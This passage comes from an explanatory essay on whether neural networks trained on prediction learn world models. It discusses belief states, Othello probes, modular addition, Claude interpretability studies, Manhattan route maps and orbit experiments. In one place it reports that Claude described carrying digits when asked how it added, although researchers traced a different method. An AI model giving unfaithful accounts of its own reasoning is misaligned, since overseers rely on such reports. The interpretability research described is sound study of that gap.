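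The belief states were spread across the network's layers, and the probe could recover them only from all the layers together, not from any one alone. Shai and colleagues explain that two belief states with the same next-token prediction can merge by the final layer, because that layer only has to produce the prediction.

Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It predicts the same source perfectly, but a linear probe can't recover the belief states from it. Perfect prediction therefore requires the information in the belief states, but not in a form that a linear probe can recover. That trained networks do represent it in this form is a finding about training. Shai and colleagues showed that their networks represent the results of Bayes' rule, but didn't test whether the networks calculate anything like it.

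The sources in these experiments had three to five hidden states and at most three tokens, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens and trains on text whose hidden states nobody can list. The belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than the network has, so a language model could hold them only in compressed form, and researchers don't know what the compression would leave out. The theory also describes the best possible predictor, and no language model predicts that well.

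### Walkers on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) extends this work to a non-ergodic process. A walker moves around a grid one square at a time and must be at a set point after exactly 20 moves. All routes that meet this condition are equally likely. The networks received only the first few moves, as a list of lefts, rights, ups and downs, and had to predict the next one.

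Suppose the walker must end where it started, and after six moves it is two squares to the right of the start, with 14 moves left. The probability that it moves left next is about 33 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent for right and about 24 per cent each for up and down. These probabilities depend only on the walker's position and the number of moves left, so a perfect predictor can treat all 225 six-move sequences that lead to that square alike.

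The transformers reached the lowest possible loss. They first calculated the walker's position. Attention averaged the vectors for all earlier moves, weighting them almost equally. The vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down, so opposite moves cancel. Four moves to the right and two to the left average one third of a square to the right per move, which is the walker's position divided by the number of moves. The network calculates the walker's position through this averaging, though critics have cited the averaging of vectors as evidence that language models blend their data. Later layers then turned the position into probabilities for the next move.

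In one version, the researchers placed obstacles so that a walker on any of three squares could only go up or down, with the same probabilities on all three. The transformers still represented the three squares differently, although predicting the next move didn't require this.

The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. These also reached the lowest possible loss, and a probe could read the walker's position from them, but the position was mixed with other information and never formed a separate stage of the calculation. The paper calls this a Rashomon effect, after the film in which several witnesses describe the same events differently. Both kinds of network had to track the walker to make their predictions, but they organised the information in different ways.

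Both kinds of network learned a non-ergodic process perfectly, which is experimental evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's view that non-ergodicity itself makes fitted models fail. The researchers didn't test the networks on walks that followed a different rule from the training walks.

### Models with the same loss

Two models with the same loss can also behave differently, because the average loss weights each context by how often it occurs. A context that never occurs in the data has zero weight, so a model can predict anything there without raising its loss.

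In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with networks trained on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb". Every string satisfies two rules. It has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the networks openings such as "abaa", which break the second rule. A network could still satisfy the first rule by adding "bb", but nothing in the training data requires it to.

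Reizinger and colleagues trained three versions of a transformer. One learned only from the ordinary strings. The other two also got extra training, one to apply the first rule to the odd openings and the other not to apply it. All three reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings, but they completed the odd openings very differently. The version without extra training made the numbers equal 43.7 per cent of the time, while an untrained network never did. The loss can't explain that figure, so the researchers attribute it to the network's inductive bias.

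Contexts that are merely rare cause almost the same problem. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up a millionth of the data, and one model's loss on it is 5 higher than another's. This raises the model's average loss by only 0.000005, which is too small to notice. Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind in a simplified mathematical setting. They show that for any predictor that can learn from examples in a prompt, there is another with practically the same loss that lacks this ability.

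This limits what Sutskever's argument can show. A predictor near the lowest possible loss must capture the distinctions that affect its training text, in proportion to their effect. But the loss doesn't determine what the predictor will output for a person of great insight who appears nowhere in the text, or which of two correlated variables it will represent as the cause. A network could also predict orbits well without having learned the law of gravity.

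### Agents that can reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) infer that a system has an internal model from what it can achieve instead of from its loss. They prove that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can observe its choices can calculate how its environment works.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. In each state it chooses an action, and fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. Every state is reachable from every other. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals and can include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent works or was trained.

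The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 30 per cent of the time. The agent can press a red button to bet that the door will open on at most $k$ of the next 100 pulls, or a blue button to bet that it will open on more than $k$. A capable agent will press blue if $k$ is 10 and red if $k$ is 60. A perfect agent switches from blue to red when $k$ goes from 29 to 30, so an observer can infer that the lever works about 30 per cent of the time. The observer can repeat this for every state and action to recover all the probabilities that govern the environment.

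If $P$ is the true probability of some transition and $\hat P$ is the observer's estimate, the error is at most

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a transition has a probability of 0.3, an agent that fails 10 per cent of the time on sequences of up to 101 sub-goals gives an estimate of that probability within 0.07 of the truth. With 10,001 sub-goals, the margin falls to 0.007. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. But for a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, 101 sub-goals give a margin of about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent's model may contain almost no information about rare events.

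The result also doesn't hold for agents that care only about the immediate effect of their next action, so an agent needs a model only when its goals take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with immediate effects can do its task perfectly even though we can't infer anything about the environment's probabilities from its choices.

Real agents probably won't meet the theorem's conditions, because they may do well on most goals but fail completely on a few. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing. The researchers still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

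The original proof applies only to agents that never choose at random and can see everything relevant. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both conditions if the failure rate is below one half. (At one half, an agent could always pick between the two buttons by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.) For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough, such as a choice between betting that the lever will work on all of several pulls and betting that it will fail on all of them.

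Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states applies even to an environment where every state looks the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the real states, so the agent has to know the probabilities to choose the right button, but it may then reach its goal without ever finding out. After the first choice, it can do no better than move at random, because the goals set no time limit. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if speed mattered. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in such an environment could be perfect without knowing anything about the hidden states. I wouldn't rely on this extension for conclusions about robots or chatbots, whose goals usually have a deadline and some way to check success.

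The bets also make the original theorem less surprising than its title suggests, because an agent that consistently backs the more likely side must have got the probabilities from somewhere. The theorem applies only to the extent that an agent is good at such bets, and everyday competence at useful tasks may not include that skill. A base model returns probabilities for the next token and pursues no goals, so it isn't an agent of this kind, although developers can build agents from it.

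Critics of AI can also use the theorem. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to succeed at a wide range of long tasks in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. Where nobody can learn such a model, no agent is guaranteed to succeed, and Landgrebe and Smith think this is true of most of human life. But the theorem also applies to people. If people do well at long tasks in some part of life, that part must be regular enough for a brain to learn, at least in the detail those tasks require.

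Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses those probabilities to plan. A probe has the same weakness, because it can find information that the rest of the network doesn't use. To test whether a network relies on an internal model, researchers have to change that model and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

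## What have researchers found inside trained networks?

Researchers can record everything that happens inside a network as it runs, but the record is thousands of unlabelled numbers for every token. Probes and interventions are two ways to interpret it.

### Probes and interventions

To build a linear probe, researchers run the network on many inputs for which they already know the quantity they want to find, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. They record the network's activity each time as a list of numbers $h$, then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

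$$w\cdot h+b$$

comes as close as possible to the right value. Then they try the probe on new inputs. If it does much better than the same kind of probe on an untrained network, training has probably put the information there.

A network may not use a quantity that a probe can read from its activity. Suppose the activity is just two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the score for the next token is $3h_1$. If $h_2$ equals the number of words so far, a probe can read the word count perfectly, yet changing $h_2$ would not change the output. A probe that is itself a small neural network may also work out a quantity by combining information that the original network never combined.

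In an intervention, researchers change a network's activity partway through the calculation and let the rest run as usual. In the example, changing $h_1$ changes the score, but changing $h_2$ does not. If researchers change the internal record of a board and the predicted moves change to suit the new board, the network is using that record. Interventions can also mislead. A very strong change can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and an unchanged output may only mean that the network also stores the information elsewhere.

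### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The moves so far determine the board, but working out the board from them requires keeping track of all the colour changes.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from about 20 million random legal games of Othello. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but almost all its predictions were legal moves. A small neural network used as a probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent when the probe was applied to an untrained network. Linear probes did much worse. In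 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the labels were the problem. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes for those categories work very well.

Li and colleagues then edited the activity until the probe read one square differently, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions had 0.12 mistakes on average, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activity alone. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce. The training games can't have contained those boards, so the network can't have memorised which moves follow them.

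Later analyses found that the network works out the board using rules, at least one of which doesn't always hold. *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient by the computer scientist Benjamin Spiegel, cites the rule that if B4 doesn't come before A4 in the list of moves, then B4 is empty. This fails in any game where a player takes B4 after A4. Spiegel concludes that the network has learned more about its training data than about Othello. He also doubts that we can learn much about language from the result, because Othello moves determine the whole board, while no description in words determines the whole physical world.

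Many partial rules can still combine to produce an accurate representation of the board, and the editing experiments show that the network uses this representation. But such a network is likely to make mistakes in games where the rules that usually correct one another all fail together.

### Information the next move doesn't need

Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported in 2024 and 2025 that the Othello network's record of the board is fragile, especially when two different boards allow the same next moves. This raises the question of why the network records squares that don't affect which moves are allowed next.

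*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the training signal that shapes a network's activity at a given position into three parts. The first comes from the loss on the next token. The second comes from the loss on later tokens. The network uses its activity at earlier positions to predict them, so training favors computing information there that will be useful later. The third arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a calculation helps at position 30, the network will also carry it out at position 12, whether or not it helps there.

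Rofin and colleagues proved that the three parts add up to the whole signal. They then retrained an Othello network and measured how much each part contributed to its record of the board. For squares that didn't affect the next legal moves, the contribution of the next-token loss was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two parts still pushed the network to learn them. Probes read these squares less accurately than the relevant ones in every layer, and the gap grew in the later layers. This explains why the network records the whole board and why parts of that record are unreliable.

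The training signal from later tokens helps explain why the transformers in the belief-state experiments kept distinctions that mattered only later. When Rofin and colleagues blocked this signal while training small models on children's stories, the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes could still read parts of speech and other simple grammar about as well as before, so the models seem to need the signal for something else.

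### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network almost completely in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, using about 30 per cent of the possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. Much later in training, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right.

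Remainders work like the hours on a clock. On an ordinary clock with 12 hours, 9 + 5 gives 2. The network's method, applied to that clock, starts by turning each number into an angle, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

This gives the position at 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by how close it is to that position:

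$$\cos\big(30^\circ\times(9+5-c)\big)$$

The right answer, 2, scores 1, but 1 and 3 both score 0.87. A second circle, on which each number turns five times as far, widens the gap. On that circle the right answer still scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number. With 113 positions the neighbours are much closer together, and the network used five circles.

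The network could no longer do the task when Nanda and colleagues removed these five components, but it did slightly better when they removed almost everything else. Gradient descent, using only a prediction loss, had found a general rule after first memorising examples. However, the network had only one layer and was trained on a single task with a neat mathematical structure.

### How language models add

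In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for similar mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others in the copy, then tested their findings by intervening on the real model.

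To add 36 and 59, Claude follows two paths at once. One produces a rough total, near 92. The other uses only the last digits, applying what is in effect a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is how people explain addition in the training text, but it doesn't match the steps the researchers traced.

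Chiang took GPT-3's failure to carry as a sign that it hadn't learned the rules of arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets this sum right by a method that isn't taught in school, and it can reuse parts of that method in other contexts. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6, after earlier periods had lasted 38 to 39 minutes. It was active again in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year of publication can be found by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

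*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) found a more scattered arrangement in open models such as Llama 3. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raise the probability of the answers that fit. The model produces the right answer because more of these neurons raise its probability than that of any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and found neither a general algorithm nor a plain list of memorised sums.

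Claude's rough estimate and its table of last digits are also partial rules. A method like this can handle sums that never occurred in the training text, but only if its rules cover the numbers. The rotation network's rule, by contrast, covers every pair it could receive.

### Intermediate steps and planned rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or directly, through a learned association of "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin". The researchers found that it used both routes together. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affects the output.

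In another experiment, the model had to finish a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

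So a system that produces one token at a time can still choose a word well before producing it. It is unclear how often Claude does this. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some. They say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples come from these successes. Some interventions also required setting features far above their normal strength. For example, to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, they had to turn up the synonym features to six times their normal strength.

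*What's the plan?* (2026) compared rhyme planning in several language models and found circuits that resemble Claude's. Rofin and colleagues, however, found little sign of planning when they examined Google's Gemma 2 on ordinary text. The model's activity does contain information about the next few tokens, but mainly because features that help predict the next token happen to help predict later ones too. Both findings could be right, because a writer has to choose the words before a rhyme to fit it, and most sentences don't require this kind of planning.

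### The "global workspace" study

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a larger study by Gurnee and colleagues of newer Claude models. For each word-like token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in the model's internal activity makes it more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average over a thousand prompts. They call this method the Jacobian lens. Unlike an ordinary probe, which finds activity that correlates with a quantity, the lens finds activity that tends to affect what the model says.

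Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens partway through the calculation. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

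The "spider" direction might have contained a trace of the number 8, in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also swapped the answers. Swaps of the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by about 17 per cent of its depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number of legs.

Researchers also tested whether different calculations can use the same representation. They replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" in a network's internal activity, then asked for the capital, the language and the continent. All three answers changed to match China. Of 192 such swaps, involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the expected answer, and 101 did when the swap was applied at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

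The study gives a clear example of a model containing information that it doesn't use for some tasks. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. When they swapped it for "French", the model said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers could not have learned which tasks used the information just by seeing the word "Spanish" in the lens.

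Researchers found a similar result with line lengths. The earlier study of line breaks had found that Claude keeps count of the characters in a line. When Claude is just continuing a text, no numbers appear in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties doesn't move the line break. But when Claude is asked how long the line is, numbers do appear, and the same swap changes its answer from 46 to 65. The activity that Claude uses to answer the question therefore plays no role in where it breaks the line.

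Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active lens directions at each position to see what depends on this part of the activity. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step fell almost to zero, while scores for judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions barely changed. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

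The paper compares these findings with global workspace theory, an account of how some information in the brain becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, but takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with one of the paper's authors, during which the study changed partly in response to their questions. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its weights, but *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

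The lens lists active concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", but, like a sum of word vectors, it doesn't show how they fit together. This limitation matters for the older debate about composition. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well organise its concepts further in ways the lens can't detect.

### The Manhattan maps

Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, where what a network has learned can be compared with a street map. The networks almost always predicted a legal next turn, and gave good routes between places they hadn't seen paired in training. But when the researchers reconstructed the map these routes implied, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The routes also got much worse when the researchers forced detours, and Vafa told MIT News that closing 1 per cent of the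 streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

A driver with an accurate map can work out a new route from any junction, but a network that has learned which turns tend to follow a particular kind of route may choose turns unreliably once a detour takes it off such a route. Checking whether the network predicts legal next turns is a weak test of whether it has an accurate map, because many different journeys allow the same next turn, just as many different Othello boards allow the same next move.

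Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, training networks on random journeys with six passes through the data instead of the original study's one. One of their several tests gave a network two routes to the same junction, with the same destination, and checked whether it continued both in the same way. Another replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one 75 per cent of the time.

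| Training method | Valid routes | Same continuation from the same junction | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0% | 65% | 85.0% |
| Several tokens ahead | 98.1% | 64% | 95.0% |
| Next token and next internal state | 98.7% | 71% | 95.0% |
| A perfect map | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All the networks scored 100 per cent on legal next turns. With longer training, the ordinary network handled detours fairly well, so some of the fragility in the original study may have come from too little training. But in about a third of cases it still treated the same junction as two different situations, depending on how the taxi had got there.

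The transformers that tracked walkers on a grid had an easier task, because they only had to add up the moves. In this data set, Manhattan has 4,580 junctions connected by 9,846 stretches of street. No formula predicts which turns are legal at each junction, so the network has to learn the connections one by one.

### Looking further ahead in training

Training a network to predict several tokens at once could fix any gaps left by next-token training. It would directly reward the network for distinguishing histories whose continuations differ only after the next token, and for treating histories alike if they lead to the same future.

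In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that this works but has a side effect. They trained a very simple model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A model that predicted one step ahead learned only the steps that occurred in the data. A model that also predicted two steps ahead strengthened a connection from A to D, which never occurred. The place two steps from A is E, and the model had learned that both C and D lead to E, so going through D also gave the right answer.

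To stop the network from skipping over the places in between, Zhong and colleagues make its internal predictions match the internal states it reaches at each later step. They report fewer illegal shortcuts and better results after disturbances, on both artificial street networks and the Manhattan routes.

Teoh and colleagues had already tried a related idea, training a network to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that a network that predicts both its next state and the next token perfectly must keep a belief state, meaning that its current state contains all the information from past tokens that helps predict future ones. This is because the network can predict a token from its current state, use that state and token to get the next state, and repeat these steps until the end of the sequence.

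The method helped considerably on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines several numbers to reach a target. An ordinary transformer solved 33.1 per cent of the puzzles and one trained with the method solved 58.7 per cent, though another that predicted eight extra tokens came close, with 57.3 per cent. The benefits for ordinary language were much smaller. Models with 1.3 billion weights averaged 58.8 per cent on a set of standard tests after normal training and at best 59.2 per cent with the new method, which also made their predictions of ordinary text slightly worse. The evidence that such training gives more coherent internal models comes mostly from puzzles and maps.

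The Othello and rotation networks refute the claim that a system trained only on prediction can't contain a model of what produced its data. The Manhattan example shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee a coherent model. In large language models, researchers have so far traced only selected steps on selected prompts. In the Dallas example, they found genuine two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut. Both led to "Austin", so researchers couldn't have detected either from the answer alone.

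## Can a model predict well without finding the law behind the data?

Two methods that agree on every familiar question may disagree on a new one. Researchers have turned a famous example of this from astronomy into a test for neural networks.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planets' positions very accurately but didn't explain why the planets moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force,

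$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

Newton's law can also be used to answer questions that Kepler's rules don't cover. If the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would be moving just fast enough to escape. Someone who knew only that planets follow ellipses couldn't work this out, because the ellipses summarise observed orbits and the question is about an intervention, which Pearl calls "doing".

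### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems to find out which kind of knowledge prediction produces. Each system had a sun and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months, divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins that served as tokens, and trained a transformer to predict the next position. In new solar systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

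The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet as an arrow, using the orbits of our own eight planets and 1 per cent of the true forces. They scaled the arrows so that the longest in each orbit had a length of one. This removes the masses from the problem, because they stay the same throughout an orbit:

$$\frac{F}{F_{\max}}=\left(\frac{r_{\min}}{r}\right)^2$$

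This ratio varies by only about 7 per cent over Earth's nearly circular orbit, so an arrow of constant length that always points at the Sun would be almost right. The transformer's arrows were inaccurate. A much simpler method did well when it was given the true positions, velocities and masses and predicted from the two most similar labelled cases. The labels therefore contained enough information for a learner that started from the right quantities.

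In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the network predicted only the size of the force, and a program searched for a formula that fit its predictions. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$. The program recovered Newton's law every time from the simpler method's predictions.

The transformer hadn't found Newton's law, but the five formulas fitted to its answers needn't describe anything it was doing. The five samples were random draws from one test set, and the same network had produced all the answers. If those answers follow no simple law, a formula search will return whatever happens to fit each draw. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which is more than this evidence supports.

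Predicting the data also required nothing beyond Kepler's laws. The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another, which is small, and calculated the positions from Kepler's equation. Every orbit was therefore a perfect ellipse, and a network could have reached the lowest possible loss by modeling motion along ellipses without representing forces. Real planets pull one another off fixed ellipses, and Newton's law can explain these deviations. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 because Uranus had strayed from its predicted path.

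### The inductive bias probe

The network might have learned quantities other than force, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It examines how the network learns a new task from a few examples and, despite its name, doesn't read the network's internal activity. The examples don't determine the answers for other inputs, and the probe measures whether the network answers those according to the true state of the world.

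In Othello, the state is the board. The researchers give each board a label of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, train the network further on 100 labelled games, and then ask it to label new ones. If a network works from the board and has learned that one order of moves gets a 1, it should also give a 1 to any other order that leads to the same board. The researchers repeat this with 100 sets of labels, because two games will often get the same label by chance. They calculate two scores:

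$$\text{same-state score}=P\big(\hat y=\hat y'\mid \text{same state}\big)$$

$$\text{different-state score}=1-P\big(\hat y=\hat y'\mid \text{different states}\big)$$

Here $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are the network's labels for two inputs. A network that gave every input the same label would do perfectly on the first score and fail the second. The published scores are rescaled so that 0 means no useful tendency and 1 is perfect.

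For orbits, the labels are weighted sums of the masses, positions and velocities, and the test is whether similar states get similar predictions. The transformer often gave different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in very different states. The results were almost identical when each system had just two bodies of comparable mass.

The researchers also used a much simpler world, in which a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. All five types of network they tested learned to predict only legal moves. But as the number of positions grew, the networks relied less on the walker's position when they learned something new. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both were trained on the same kind of data with the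 same objective, so the difference came from their design.

The Othello results are harder to interpret. After pretraining, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time, but its probe scores were no better than those of a transformer that learned the labels without pretraining on games.

| Transformer on Othello | No pretraining | Pretrained on games |
|---|---|---|
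| Same-state score | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Different-state score | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy at judging which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |

The last row comes from a separate test in which the networks learned to judge a real property of the board. Pretraining helped a great deal on that test, so the network must have learned something useful about the board. The probe's random labels are a stricter test because the network has to distinguish every board from every other. The pretrained transformer was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Its different-state score was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for the rest. This fits the earlier finding that its record of the board is least reliable where it doesn't affect the next move.

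### A test of language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing numbers. They didn't tell the models that these numbers were forces.

In the published example, the number is 0.0000291 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The sun is at (0, 0), so the squared distance is 728. Anyone who suspects an inverse-square law can multiply the two to get 0.0212, then divide 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other point to predict the number there. For the final position, (−20.28, −15.66), the prediction is 0.0000323.

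Most of the models' answers were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training text. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The test does show that a model can fail to recognise a case of a law that its training text describes.

### Space, noise and memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why the transformer hadn't found Newton's law, starting with the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins spans only a seventieth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. But before training, the vectors for neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn which bins are close together.

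In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token vectors with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. The vectors preserved the rough layout of space, but a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. Using simpler, wave-shaped data, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

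$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

By this formula, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

A poor map of space may only partly explain the failure. It would make the force hard to calculate, because gravity depends on distance. But a network that predicts positions so accurately must have the coordinates in some form, and Liu and colleagues accept that it could store them in a way that a linear probe misses.

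They then let the network read and produce the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with squared error as the loss. A planet's past motion allows only one next position, so there aren't several possible answers for the network to average. But small mistakes built up when the network used its own predictions as input, and the simulated planets soon fell into the sun or flew off. The researchers therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, these networks forecast better than networks that used tokens, at every training set size. They could do worse without it, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that tokens worked better.

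These changes produced a network that fitted ellipses, but still not one that represented forces precisely. For that, Liu and colleagues had to shorten its memory. If the time step $\Delta t$ is short, Newton's law gives the next position from the last two:

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-GM\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. Suppose $GM=1$, the time step is 0.2, and a planet on a circle of radius 1 has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). In a straight line it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches its true position to three decimal places.

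The researchers trained networks that could see either 100 past positions or just two, then used linear probes to look for the shape of the ellipse and for the force. The probes reached these values of $R^2$:

| Past positions available | Shape and direction of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Between these extremes, networks with longer memories represented the ellipse better and the force less well. The long-memory networks also made better forecasts. The noise that had worked best in the earlier tests was about half the distance this planet covers in one step, so a network can estimate the planet's speed only roughly from two noisy positions. With 100 positions, it can average out much of the noise by fitting an ellipse through them.

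These results don't show that the network with the short memory discovered Newton's law. The formula above can be rearranged to give the force as a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one, so a linear probe should be able to find the direction and size of the pull along each axis in almost any accurate network that has all three positions available. The overall strength of the force isn't a weighted sum of this kind, so the high score for strength is better evidence. Every orbit in these data also had a sun of the same mass. In the original simulations the sun's mass varied, and two positions wouldn't have been enough to work out the mass.

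The network with the long memory also had the information needed to calculate the force, because for a given sun the force depends only on the planet's current position. The two networks differed in which quantities were easy to read from them. Liu and colleagues didn't run the inductive bias probe on either network, so we don't know whether the second would have learned new physics tasks faster.

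### Choosing the learner with the answer known

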